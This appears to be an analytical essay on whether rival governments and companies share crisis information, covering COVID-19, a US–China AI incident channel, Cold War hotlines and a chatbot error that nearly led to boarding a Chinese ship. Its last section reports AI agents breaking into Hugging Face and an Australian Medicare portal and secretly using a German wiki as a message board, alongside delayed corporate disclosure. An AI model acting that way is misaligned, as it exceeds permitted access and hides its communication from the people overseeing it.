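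The scientists' decision was perhaps the most valuable act of disclosure in the pandemic, and it did not depend on trust between Beijing and Washington. Relations between the two governments soon got worse. American officials blamed China for the pandemic, and in March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the virus's origin, which is still in dispute. The next month China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing. When a WHO-convened international team visited Wuhan in early 2021, its members had trouble getting raw data, according to WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus.

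Countries that had no dispute over the virus's origins then came into conflict over vaccines. In mid-January 2021, Tedros reported that at least 49 richer countries had administered more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered 25 in total. Mistrust could have contributed, since each government doubted that others would share later. But even a minister who fully trusted foreign governments would have faced voters who wanted to be vaccinated first. There were too few doses for everyone, so governments gained more by keeping them than by sharing, as in the T = 5 case, where building trust changes nothing.

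Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a cautionary example. Official figures put deaths at over 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of between 19.2 million and 36.3 million excess deaths. They blame the poor response on disputed origins, politicised expertise, a weak WHO and national interests that overrode a shared threat. The harm was also uneven. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimates that China had about 1 infection per 1,000 people up to the end of September 2021, against 433 per 1,000 worldwide. During those 21 months, Beijing could regard the disease as something that other governments were failing to control.

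The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after three years of negotiations. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported a committee vote of 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions. But the agreement cannot take effect until governments finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens, their genetic sequences, and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

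Negotiators of the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline. On 1 May 2026 they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and three weeks later the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Both include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, but they differ over where samples and data should be held and when a company has to start sharing benefits. Under the African countries' proposal, samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them.

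At the opening of the November round, Algeria, speaking for the African countries, argued that governments supplying pathogens would not trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan added that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". These governments would have to hand over a pathogen first and then wait for the vaccine, and they remember waiting in 2021. They want contracts and a traceable record because they don't expect goodwill to be enough. In September, almost every regional bloc had asked for binding contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

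News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair saw considerable progress on both access and benefits by the end of the November talks. The members now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). So the agreement is still not in force almost seven years after the first cases. Governments did amend the older health regulations, and those amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025.

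### Why governments report outbreaks late

Studies of many outbreaks give a better idea of why governments keep quiet than COVID-19 alone does. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop analysed how quickly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that unwillingness to report causes delay, as well as the weak surveillance that policymakers usually blame. Countries more exposed to trade took longer to report, as did those whose governments faced more political opposition at home.

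Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that governments hide outbreaks because other countries cannot credibly promise not to impose excessive restrictions once they find out. In both the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, nearly a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers that WHO had advised against.

The assurance game shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a government which discloses an outbreak expects to lose b in trade, whatever the others disclose. With the original payoffs, R falls from 4 to 4 − b and S from 0 to −b, and the trust threshold becomes

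p* = (2 + b) / ((1 − b) + (2 + b)) = (2 + b) / 3.

At b = 0.5 the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83. At b = 1 it reaches 1, and the government discloses only if it is certain that the others will too.

This differs from the usual account of mistrust because the countries that close their borders may wish the reporting government no harm. They are protecting their own people, or want to look as if they are. The reporting government can be sure of its neighbours' good intentions and still expect to suffer for reporting honestly. In the payments case, A might stay silent at 10:00 because it expects B and C to ban its company's agents for a year, however friendly C is.

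Mengesha expects emergency declarations to help governments coordinate, but *Provoking Barriers* argues that WHO's declarations may encourage the barriers its rules are supposed to prevent, because governments face no penalty for ignoring its advice. In *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern during COVID-19, when more states restricted their borders after WHO declared an emergency and again after it called the outbreak a pandemic. The restrictions followed WHO's announcements, but governments were also watching the virus spread, so the announcements may not have caused all of the increase.

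Aid encourages countries to report outbreaks, while barriers discourage them. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the Hajj in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and reporting fell. After another large outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported, and some countries began reporting for the first time. If reporting brings aid worth a, the threshold becomes (2 + b − a) / 3. With b = 0.5 and a = 1, the threshold is 0.5, which is lower than in the original game even with the barriers still in place.

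### Trust among citizens

The best-known numbers on trust and COVID-19 concern trust within countries. Bollyky and colleagues estimated infection rates in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and adjusted them for factors governments can do little about during an outbreak, such as season, altitude, population density and national income. They then tested 28 other factors one at a time, including health spending, measures of preparedness, corruption and trust.

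Countries where more people trusted their government, or said that most people can be trusted, had lower infection rates. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 12.9% of infections worldwide (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%). For trust in other people, the figure is 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Among richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, those with higher trust also had higher vaccination rates.

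The link between trust and infection rates may not be causal. Places where people distrust each other also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and testing factors one at a time cannot separate their effects from those of distrust. The basic adjustments and the two trust measures together left 60.6% of the variation in infection rates unexplained. A review, *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?*, describes a cross-country study in which infections peaked early in both low-trust and high-trust societies. People who trust each other also meet more often, which helps a virus spread.

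The study found that countries with high scores on standard indices of pandemic preparedness did no better on infections or on deaths per infection. A government can have laboratories and emergency plans and still respond badly. This weakens any simple claim that institutions are what matters, although the indices rate national systems, not international bodies such as WHO. The study provides no evidence about whether Beijing and Washington trusted each other, or whether mutual trust would have helped.

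### Comparing the four crises

Wilkinson and colleagues consider blame as well as equal harm and existing institutions. They expect a crisis with a disputed origin or an obvious culprit to produce few lasting rules. The financial crisis and COVID-19 fit this expectation fairly well. The Financial Stability Board was in place seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, while governments are still negotiating the Pandemic Agreement's annex.

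Chernobyl fits much less well, though the same paper cites it as a success. The fallout reached the Soviet Union and Europe but hardly affected the United States, so the harm to the two superpowers was very unequal. There was also an obvious government to blame. Both superpowers still signed the 1986 conventions within five months. One difference from COVID-19 is that the Soviet Union admitted the accident within days, so nobody had to argue about where the radiation came from. Another is that the conventions were easy to comply with, whereas the pandemic annex determines who gets scarce vaccines.

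Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three main cases to illustrate different types of response and then derived the conditions for success from them, so the same cases cannot confirm those conditions. They also measure success differently across the cases, by worldwide rules after the financial crisis and by domestic British reforms after WannaCry. They acknowledge leaving much out and describe the chapter as a source of lessons rather than a full audit of the crises.

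Adding Chernobyl makes only four cases. Four explanations that can each be present or absent give 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most four of them. Anyone who picks cases afterwards already knows how they ended, and may be inclined to judge that the cause was clear wherever governments cooperated. Famous crises are also a biased sample, because historians might never hear of a problem that officials from two rival countries quietly resolved by phone in an afternoon.

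Even so, a few cases can disprove a strong claim. Chernobyl shows that rivals can agree on crisis rules without first trusting each other. Ireland's guarantee, Britain's treatment of Landsbanki and the vaccine shortage show that friendly governments can behave like rivals when there is too little to share. Mistrust seems to matter more in the first days of a crisis. Secretive governments did not promptly volunteer embarrassing facts about Chernobyl or COVID-19. The outside world got its most useful early information from a Swedish power plant in the first case and a Shanghai laboratory in the second. An AI crisis that lasts for hours would fall entirely within that early period.

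The entries below are judgements, and the column on trust is the least certain, because nobody measured trust between these governments at the time.

| Crisis | Trust between governments | Harm to major powers | Institutions in place | Clarity of cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Low, perhaps rising | Unequal | IAEA, with guidelines already written | Source known within days, design faults acknowledged years later | Late disclosure, then two treaties in five months |
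| Financial crisis | High among central bankers, mixed elsewhere | Widespread but unequal | Central banks, G20, the FSB's predecessor | Mechanism understood, location of losses unclear | Fast joint action and lasting rules, with poorer countries left out |
| WannaCry | Hardly tested | Scattered | National bodies only | Remedy found in hours, culprit named after seven months | Quick containment, few new international rules |
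| COVID-19 | Low between the US and China | Very unequal at first | WHO, without enforcement powers | Virus identified in weeks, origin still disputed | Blame and hoarding, then an agreement not yet in force |

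## Whether rival governments will warn each other

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a line through which each government can alert the other to a serious AI incident. The channel is supposed to produce earlier warnings than the world had of Chernobyl or COVID-19. The two countries make the most powerful AI models and distrust each other, so their channel should show whether a warning system can work without trust.

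### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed under President Joe Biden. The idea of further talks came up again when Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, though accounts of that summit differ. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries had agreed to new talks, with few details, while Lim and Kok describe the idea as discussed but not formalised.

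On 8 September, according to Lim and Kok, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six companies from China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of running "malicious campaigns" to copy US models. The companies allegedly used distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a strong model. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's without permission. OpenAI had already suspected DeepSeek of this in January 2025. The agencies added that the copying probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker accusation than directing the copying, but it extended the complaint from the companies to the Chinese state. China called the accusation groundless.

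The talks continued despite the accusation, which could easily have ended them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York 12 days later, said that the AI dialogue now existed and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, a description that leaves out the one in Geneva.

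Trump sounded much less interested. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his summit with Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Beside him a few hours later, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two governments still agreed at the summit to a dialogue and an incident channel, which the White House announced late on Friday 25 September and the Chinese government on Saturday.

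Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He also warned against illusions, since the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". The following Monday, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

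Trump and Xi met again that week in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he called an American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

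By early December there was no public sign that the channel had opened or that either side had used it. It was also unclear whether the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen counted as the AI exchange promised for November. This lack of public information proves little, because both governments could open and use the channel without announcing it.

### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own short text. The American text is in a White House fact sheet on the state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the relevant sentences of both.

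| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | Already established | The two sides agree to establish them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

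The texts are close in substance. Both promise a channel that does not exist yet, and neither requires anyone to use it. The small differences in tense and date could be due to drafting or translation.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text never uses it, so the governments published different accounts of whether they had agreed on a word. This matters little in a press release, but it could be awkward in an emergency, because an official who takes "SI incident" in the researchers' sense might decide that an ordinary chatbot's mistake is not worth reporting.

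Bessent's descriptions of the channel vary more than the texts do. In September he spoke of AI incidents that could threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by November he was describing it as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Suppose criminals in a third country use a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack American hospitals. That would threaten national security, but it is hard to say whose incident it would be. Beijing could argue that it no longer controls the model, and perhaps only Washington would know about the attack.

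According to China's text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which could matter as much as the AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the Chinese statement light on details. If an AI error leads to a confrontation at sea, officials will have to know which line to use, but the governments have not said how the AI channel and the military arrangement will relate to each other.

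### What the governments have not decided

Neither government has said who will staff the channel. The politicians who negotiated it, a treasury secretary and a vice-premier who runs economic policy, do not handle overnight emergency calls. A line between finance ministries would work well enough for the payments failure but not for a runaway cyberattack, which security agencies would handle. Those agencies also have the most reason to treat an incoming alert as intelligence. The choice of office will therefore affect both how quickly someone understands a message and what else they do with it.

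The two countries also have not said what must be reported. A low bar would cover near misses and produce many messages, some of them false alarms, while a high bar might leave the line unused for years, so nobody would know whether it worked. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice, so one could misread a technical event as an attack.

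Someone then has to judge how severe the incident is. The obvious choice is the government of the country where it starts, which has the best information but also the strongest motive to call the incident minor. A joint scale with simple triggers would make it harder to understate an incident. For example, the governments could agree to report any AI system that keeps running for an hour after its operator has tried to stop it, or any that enters a hospital's or power company's network abroad. These triggers are easy to judge because they do not depend on intent or the amount of damage.

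The published texts also do not specify what should happen after an alert. They could require the recipient to reply within a set time, or to promise not to publish the details or not to retaliate while engineers investigate. Without such rules, a government that sends a warning does not know how the recipient will respond.

Manoj Harjani told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement is a key element still missing. Governments depend on companies for the facts in a warning and for engineers who can act on it. The channel might let company staff join a call between the governments or send technical data alongside an alert. However, American firms may not want to describe their failures to a government whose companies, according to Washington, copy their models. A description of how a model failed can also help a competitor understand how the model works.

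The United States and China have made a more specific agreement before. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed to hold a high-level dialogue about cybercrime and set up a hotline for officials whose requests were going unanswered. They also agreed that ministers would review how promptly and how well each side responded. The dialogue's 2017 successor met only once, so a detailed agreement does not guarantee that talks will continue. But the 2015 agreement gave officials a standard they could cite when they complained, which the 2026 texts do not.

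Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to get in the way, according to EconoTimes. Such exchanges would be a sensible use of the first months. If the two sides shared a few harmless reports on old incidents, they would find out whether they classify incidents the same way before they had to rely on such reports in a crisis.

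### The cargo ship

A case made public two days before the New York talks shows how hard these questions are. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, personnel across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

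According to WJCW's *AI Error Nearly Led U.S. Military to Intercept Chinese Ship* (2026), a summary of CNN's story, an analyst at Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to combine public information with classified signals intelligence. The chatbot misidentified material listed in a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The finding was then formatted as an ordinary intelligence report and sent through military channels. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials reviewed the intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

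CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, which makes that judgement hard to assess. US Central Command did not immediately comment. The published accounts do not mention any American message to Beijing while the aircraft were airborne or in the months before the story broke.

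No published source establishes that the near miss was the reason for the incident channel. Leaders had been discussing an AI dialogue since May. CNN's story and the proposal were two days apart, but the near miss itself had happened earlier. Bessent may have known about the ship for months or may have learned of it from the news.

In this case, a channel would have been useful after a boarding. A US official could then have told a Chinese counterpart within the hour that the search was based on a computer error, and offered the manifest and the faulty analysis as evidence. The channel could not have prevented the mistake, because the Americans did not know they had made one until the review. They could have asked China about the cargo, but a navy that suspects a ship of carrying nuclear components will not want to warn its owner.

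The agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen would not have helped either, because people took part at every stage. An analyst chose to use the chatbot, officers acted on the report, and other officials caught the mistake. A rule against autonomous military action does not cover an AI system that gives humans false information and leaves the decision to them. Bessent's wording also shifted within one interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and a boarding might not count as major. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 version covers far more, but neither country has an obvious way to check whether a human in the other's headquarters made a decision or merely approved the AI's choice.

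### The line between Moscow and Washington

Most such arrangements are modelled on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, an important letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President John F. Kennedy, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to hand his telegrams to a bicycle messenger. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963, and the line, a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, opened on 30 August. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to translate accurately. Operators tested the line every hour, with the Americans sending passages from Shakespeare and the Soviets sending Chekhov.

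The hotline was first used in a crisis during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages, although they had never met. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and US carriers launched aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have taken this for an American entry into the war. Johnson used the hotline to explain what the aircraft were for, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt. This is very close to what an AI incident channel ought to do, because one side explained an alarming action before the other could misread it, and the other made use of the explanation.

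In *Trusting through the Moscow–Washington Hotline* (2020), Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon argue that the hotline not only carried messages quickly but also contributed to stability through the roles leaders take on when they use it. A leader who sends a message acts as one of two people responsible for preventing a nuclear war, and a leader who answers accepts the same responsibility. On this account, trust can grow from using a hotline, so governments don't need to have it before they set one up.

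This would help explain why two hostile governments maintained the hotline for decades, but it is hard to prove. After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments badly wanted to avoid another, and that wish could explain both the hotline and the restraint. Even if both governments trusted the line, not every message sent on it was true. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter said publicly that this was false.

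In a later arrangement closer in subject to the AI channel, the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to extend an existing link between their nuclear risk centres to serious cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the coming election. Moscow received the message, but it was a complaint about Russian conduct. Governments find it much easier to use such a line to accuse a rival than to admit a failure of their own, and an AI channel that carried only accusations would add little to what embassies already do.

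### Calls that nobody answered

The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. The two countries agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until 14 May.

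The United States said its intelligence analysts had identified the wrong building, but many people in China never believed it. In the cargo ship case, an analyst's error also caused a Chinese civilian object to be mistaken for a military target, and only a late check stopped the operation. Had US forces boarded the ship, Washington would have given Beijing much the same explanation, except that the mistake would have involved a chatbot rather than an outdated map.

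In April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, spent hours trying to get Chinese officials on the phone. The two defence ministries got a telephone link in 2008, but Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that when Americans tried the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

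Some calls did get through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack, and he assured Li that none was coming. The calls were arranged in advance, the two officers already knew each other, and no one had just been killed. The Chinese side seems to have been more willing to talk about a possible danger than about an event for which the public wanted someone punished.

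### Why a working line stays silent

An officer in Beijing who receives a hotline call an hour after a collision may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position. He is safer not answering than answering with nothing to say, and this kind of problem is more common than faulty equipment. Chinese officials have also objected that hotlines and rules for safe encounters reassure American forces that they can operate close to China without serious consequences, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. Refusing to talk is also a way to show anger. Xiao's point about trust as a precondition applies here, since a government that sees conversation as a reward for good behaviour will withdraw it when the other side has behaved badly.

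The party with the bad news has its own reasons to hesitate. Suppose US officials think that silence after an AI failure carries a 10% risk of a confrontation that would cost them 50, on some common scale. A warning costs 3 in exposed secrets and embarrassment, and it prevents the confrontation only if someone in Beijing reads it in time and believes it. If r is the chance of that, a warning is worth sending when

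0.10 × 50 × r > 3, or r > 0.6.

If the Americans see a 90% chance that Beijing will read the message in time and an 80% chance that it will then believe it, r, the chance of both, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and they send it. If they see only a 50% chance that someone will read it in time, r falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and they don't send it. A few unanswered calls can therefore put a line out of use for years without either government deciding to close it. Successful tests can have the opposite effect. Hourly tests on the Moscow line gave each side good reason to expect that somebody would read the next message, though they revealed nothing about Soviet intentions.

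The same calculation explains why near misses go unreported. Once officials had called off the boarding of the cargo ship, the risk of a confrontation over it dropped to perhaps 1%. A warning was then worth at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, even over a perfect line, while the downside of sending it was 3. Yet the two governments could learn most from near misses. To get these reports, they will have to either reduce the downside of reporting, for example by promising not to publish the reports, or require it.

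One government's statements about its motives can also raise the other's cost of giving a warning. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the AI talks as "self-preservation". In Chow's account, she argued that dialogue shows Washington where China's AI is heading, where it has succeeded or failed, and what its vulnerabilities are, which the United States would need to know before it could exploit them. This is a good argument for convincing sceptics in Washington to keep talking. But a Chinese official who reads it sees a former American diplomat saying that disclosure may lead to exploitation, and so has reason to put the cost of a warning well above 3.

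### Cooperation without trust, or a symbol

Supporters of the channel can cite its timing as evidence that governments can cooperate before they trust each other. American agencies accused Chinese firms of theft on 8 September, and within three weeks the two governments had agreed to warn each other of AI incidents. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead two months later despite new chip restrictions. Sun Chenghao thinks the arrangement could become the first US–China mechanism made specifically for AI crises. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggests an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

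Sceptics can reply that the agreement doesn't require either side to report, answer or change anything it does, so even a government that expected the other to cheat could sign. In the assurance game, S is practically equal to P for signing, so the trust threshold is close to zero. The threshold for using the line could be as high as ever. Both leaders also benefited from the announcement itself. Trump could show that he was managing a danger that worried voters while refusing new guardrails, and Xi could appear as a responsible partner. Harjani expects little to change in the competition.

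So far the evidence fits both readings. The sceptics are right that a signature shows very little, but they cannot conclude from the silence since September that the channel does not work. Suppose the channel works, there is a 50% chance of a reportable incident in its first year, and the public would hear of an alert 30% of the time. The chance of public silence all year is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. An observer who initially thought it 50% likely that the channel works should still put the probability at 0.85 / (0.85 + 1), or 46%, after 12 months without news.

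A known incident would be far more informative. Suppose a real channel would carry a warning in 70% of serious cases and a symbolic one in 10%. If a serious American AI failure became public and Beijing had learned of it from the newspapers, the same observer should lower the estimate that the channel is real from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. If Washington had warned Beijing first, the estimate should rise to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. The percentages are guesses, but the contrast does not depend much on them.

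Some messages would be better evidence than others that rival governments will warn each other. An alert about criminals or terrorists in a third country is easy to send because it embarrasses neither government. A test message, or the names of the people on duty, would show that the line exists, which no one can confirm at present. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, call for "a habit of talking". The hourly tests of 1963 suggest that they are right to value routine, but regular meetings could also continue for years without either side sending a warning when it mattered.

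How the recipient responds to a warning is also evidence. If Beijing received an American warning and then asked technical questions, alerted its own operators and held off from public accusations for a day, it would be treating the line as Kosygin did in 1967. If it published the message to embarrass Washington, Washington would probably not send another. The timing of a call matters as well, because a line that works when relations are good but closes after a dispute over Taiwan or chips would fail in the conditions it is meant for.

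The strongest evidence that a government takes the channel seriously would be a prompt report of its own failure that the other side could not have discovered. No government that saw the channel as only a symbol would volunteer that a chatbot used by one of its analysts had nearly led it to send armed men onto a Chinese ship. Washington could have told Beijing about that incident in the spring, but nothing made public so far indicates that it did.

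## Whether companies and governments will share what they know

The US military discovered its own mistake about the cargo ship, so the US government had the facts and could choose whether to share them. In most AI incidents, a company learns the facts first, and its government can share only what the company has reported. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran the agents behind several incidents in 2026. Investigators, journalists and a parliament have since published much of what those involved knew and when they knew it.

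### The information gap

As in the payments failure, the developer usually has the records of what its agents did, while the affected government sees only the damage. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI searched back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government service. The Australian government had no such records.

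Few governments could search AI companies' systems themselves. OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, Reuters reported. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies testing AI models, reports funding of about £66 million (roughly $90 million) a year. Annualized, OpenAI's spending was about 150 times that. The American institute's 2024 budget was $10 million. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure includes the cost of building models, while the institutes only have to test them. Still, a government with that kind of budget will mostly have to ask the company what happened in a crisis.

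OpenAI's knowledge was also incomplete. It could tell the Australians that it had found no evidence that its model had reached personal information, but the agency that ran the service was better placed to judge how sensitive its files were.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's agents began the main part of their attack on Hugging Face on 8 July 2026, and it peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, KQED reported, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly. For about a week,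 OpenAI knew less about the incident than Hugging Face did, so if Hugging Face had asked on 16 July whether OpenAI was involved, an honest answer would have been wrong.

In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers thought the activity went beyond what the company had described. Neither side found evidence linking the May activity to the July attack. Another case affected the software repository RubyGems. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after outside researchers, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity.

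The Australian case took much longer. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. At 2:42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the email until the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the two national cyber security offices did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident publicly on 24 September, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare,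 Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

The news therefore took 92 days to get from the portal to the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not yet documented what its agent had done. For at least 29 days it knew and did not tell the Australians, and the last nine days passed within the Australian government. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, and the 29 days are hard to defend. But mistrust or a wish to conceal can explain at most those 29 days, less than a third of the delay. Better monitoring at OpenAI and a better contact point in Canberra could have removed most of the rest.

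In a third case, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September, and did not say in its statement when it had found out.

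| Incident | When OpenAI knew | How the affected party found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July, a week after the attack peaked | By its own monitoring, before 16 July | From Hugging Face on 16 July, then from OpenAI on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | By 12 August, up to 54 days afterwards | From OpenAI's email of 10 September | From the prime minister on 24 September |
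| German wiki | Weeks before September, according to employees | Moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June | From Reuters in early September |

OpenAI made its fastest admission after the victim had gone public, when an investigation was likely to identify the company anyway. It was slower to speak when few outsiders were looking. Three cases from one company are a small sample, but they fit what we would expect of a company that weighs the harm it would suffer by speaking against the chance of exposure.

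### What companies fear

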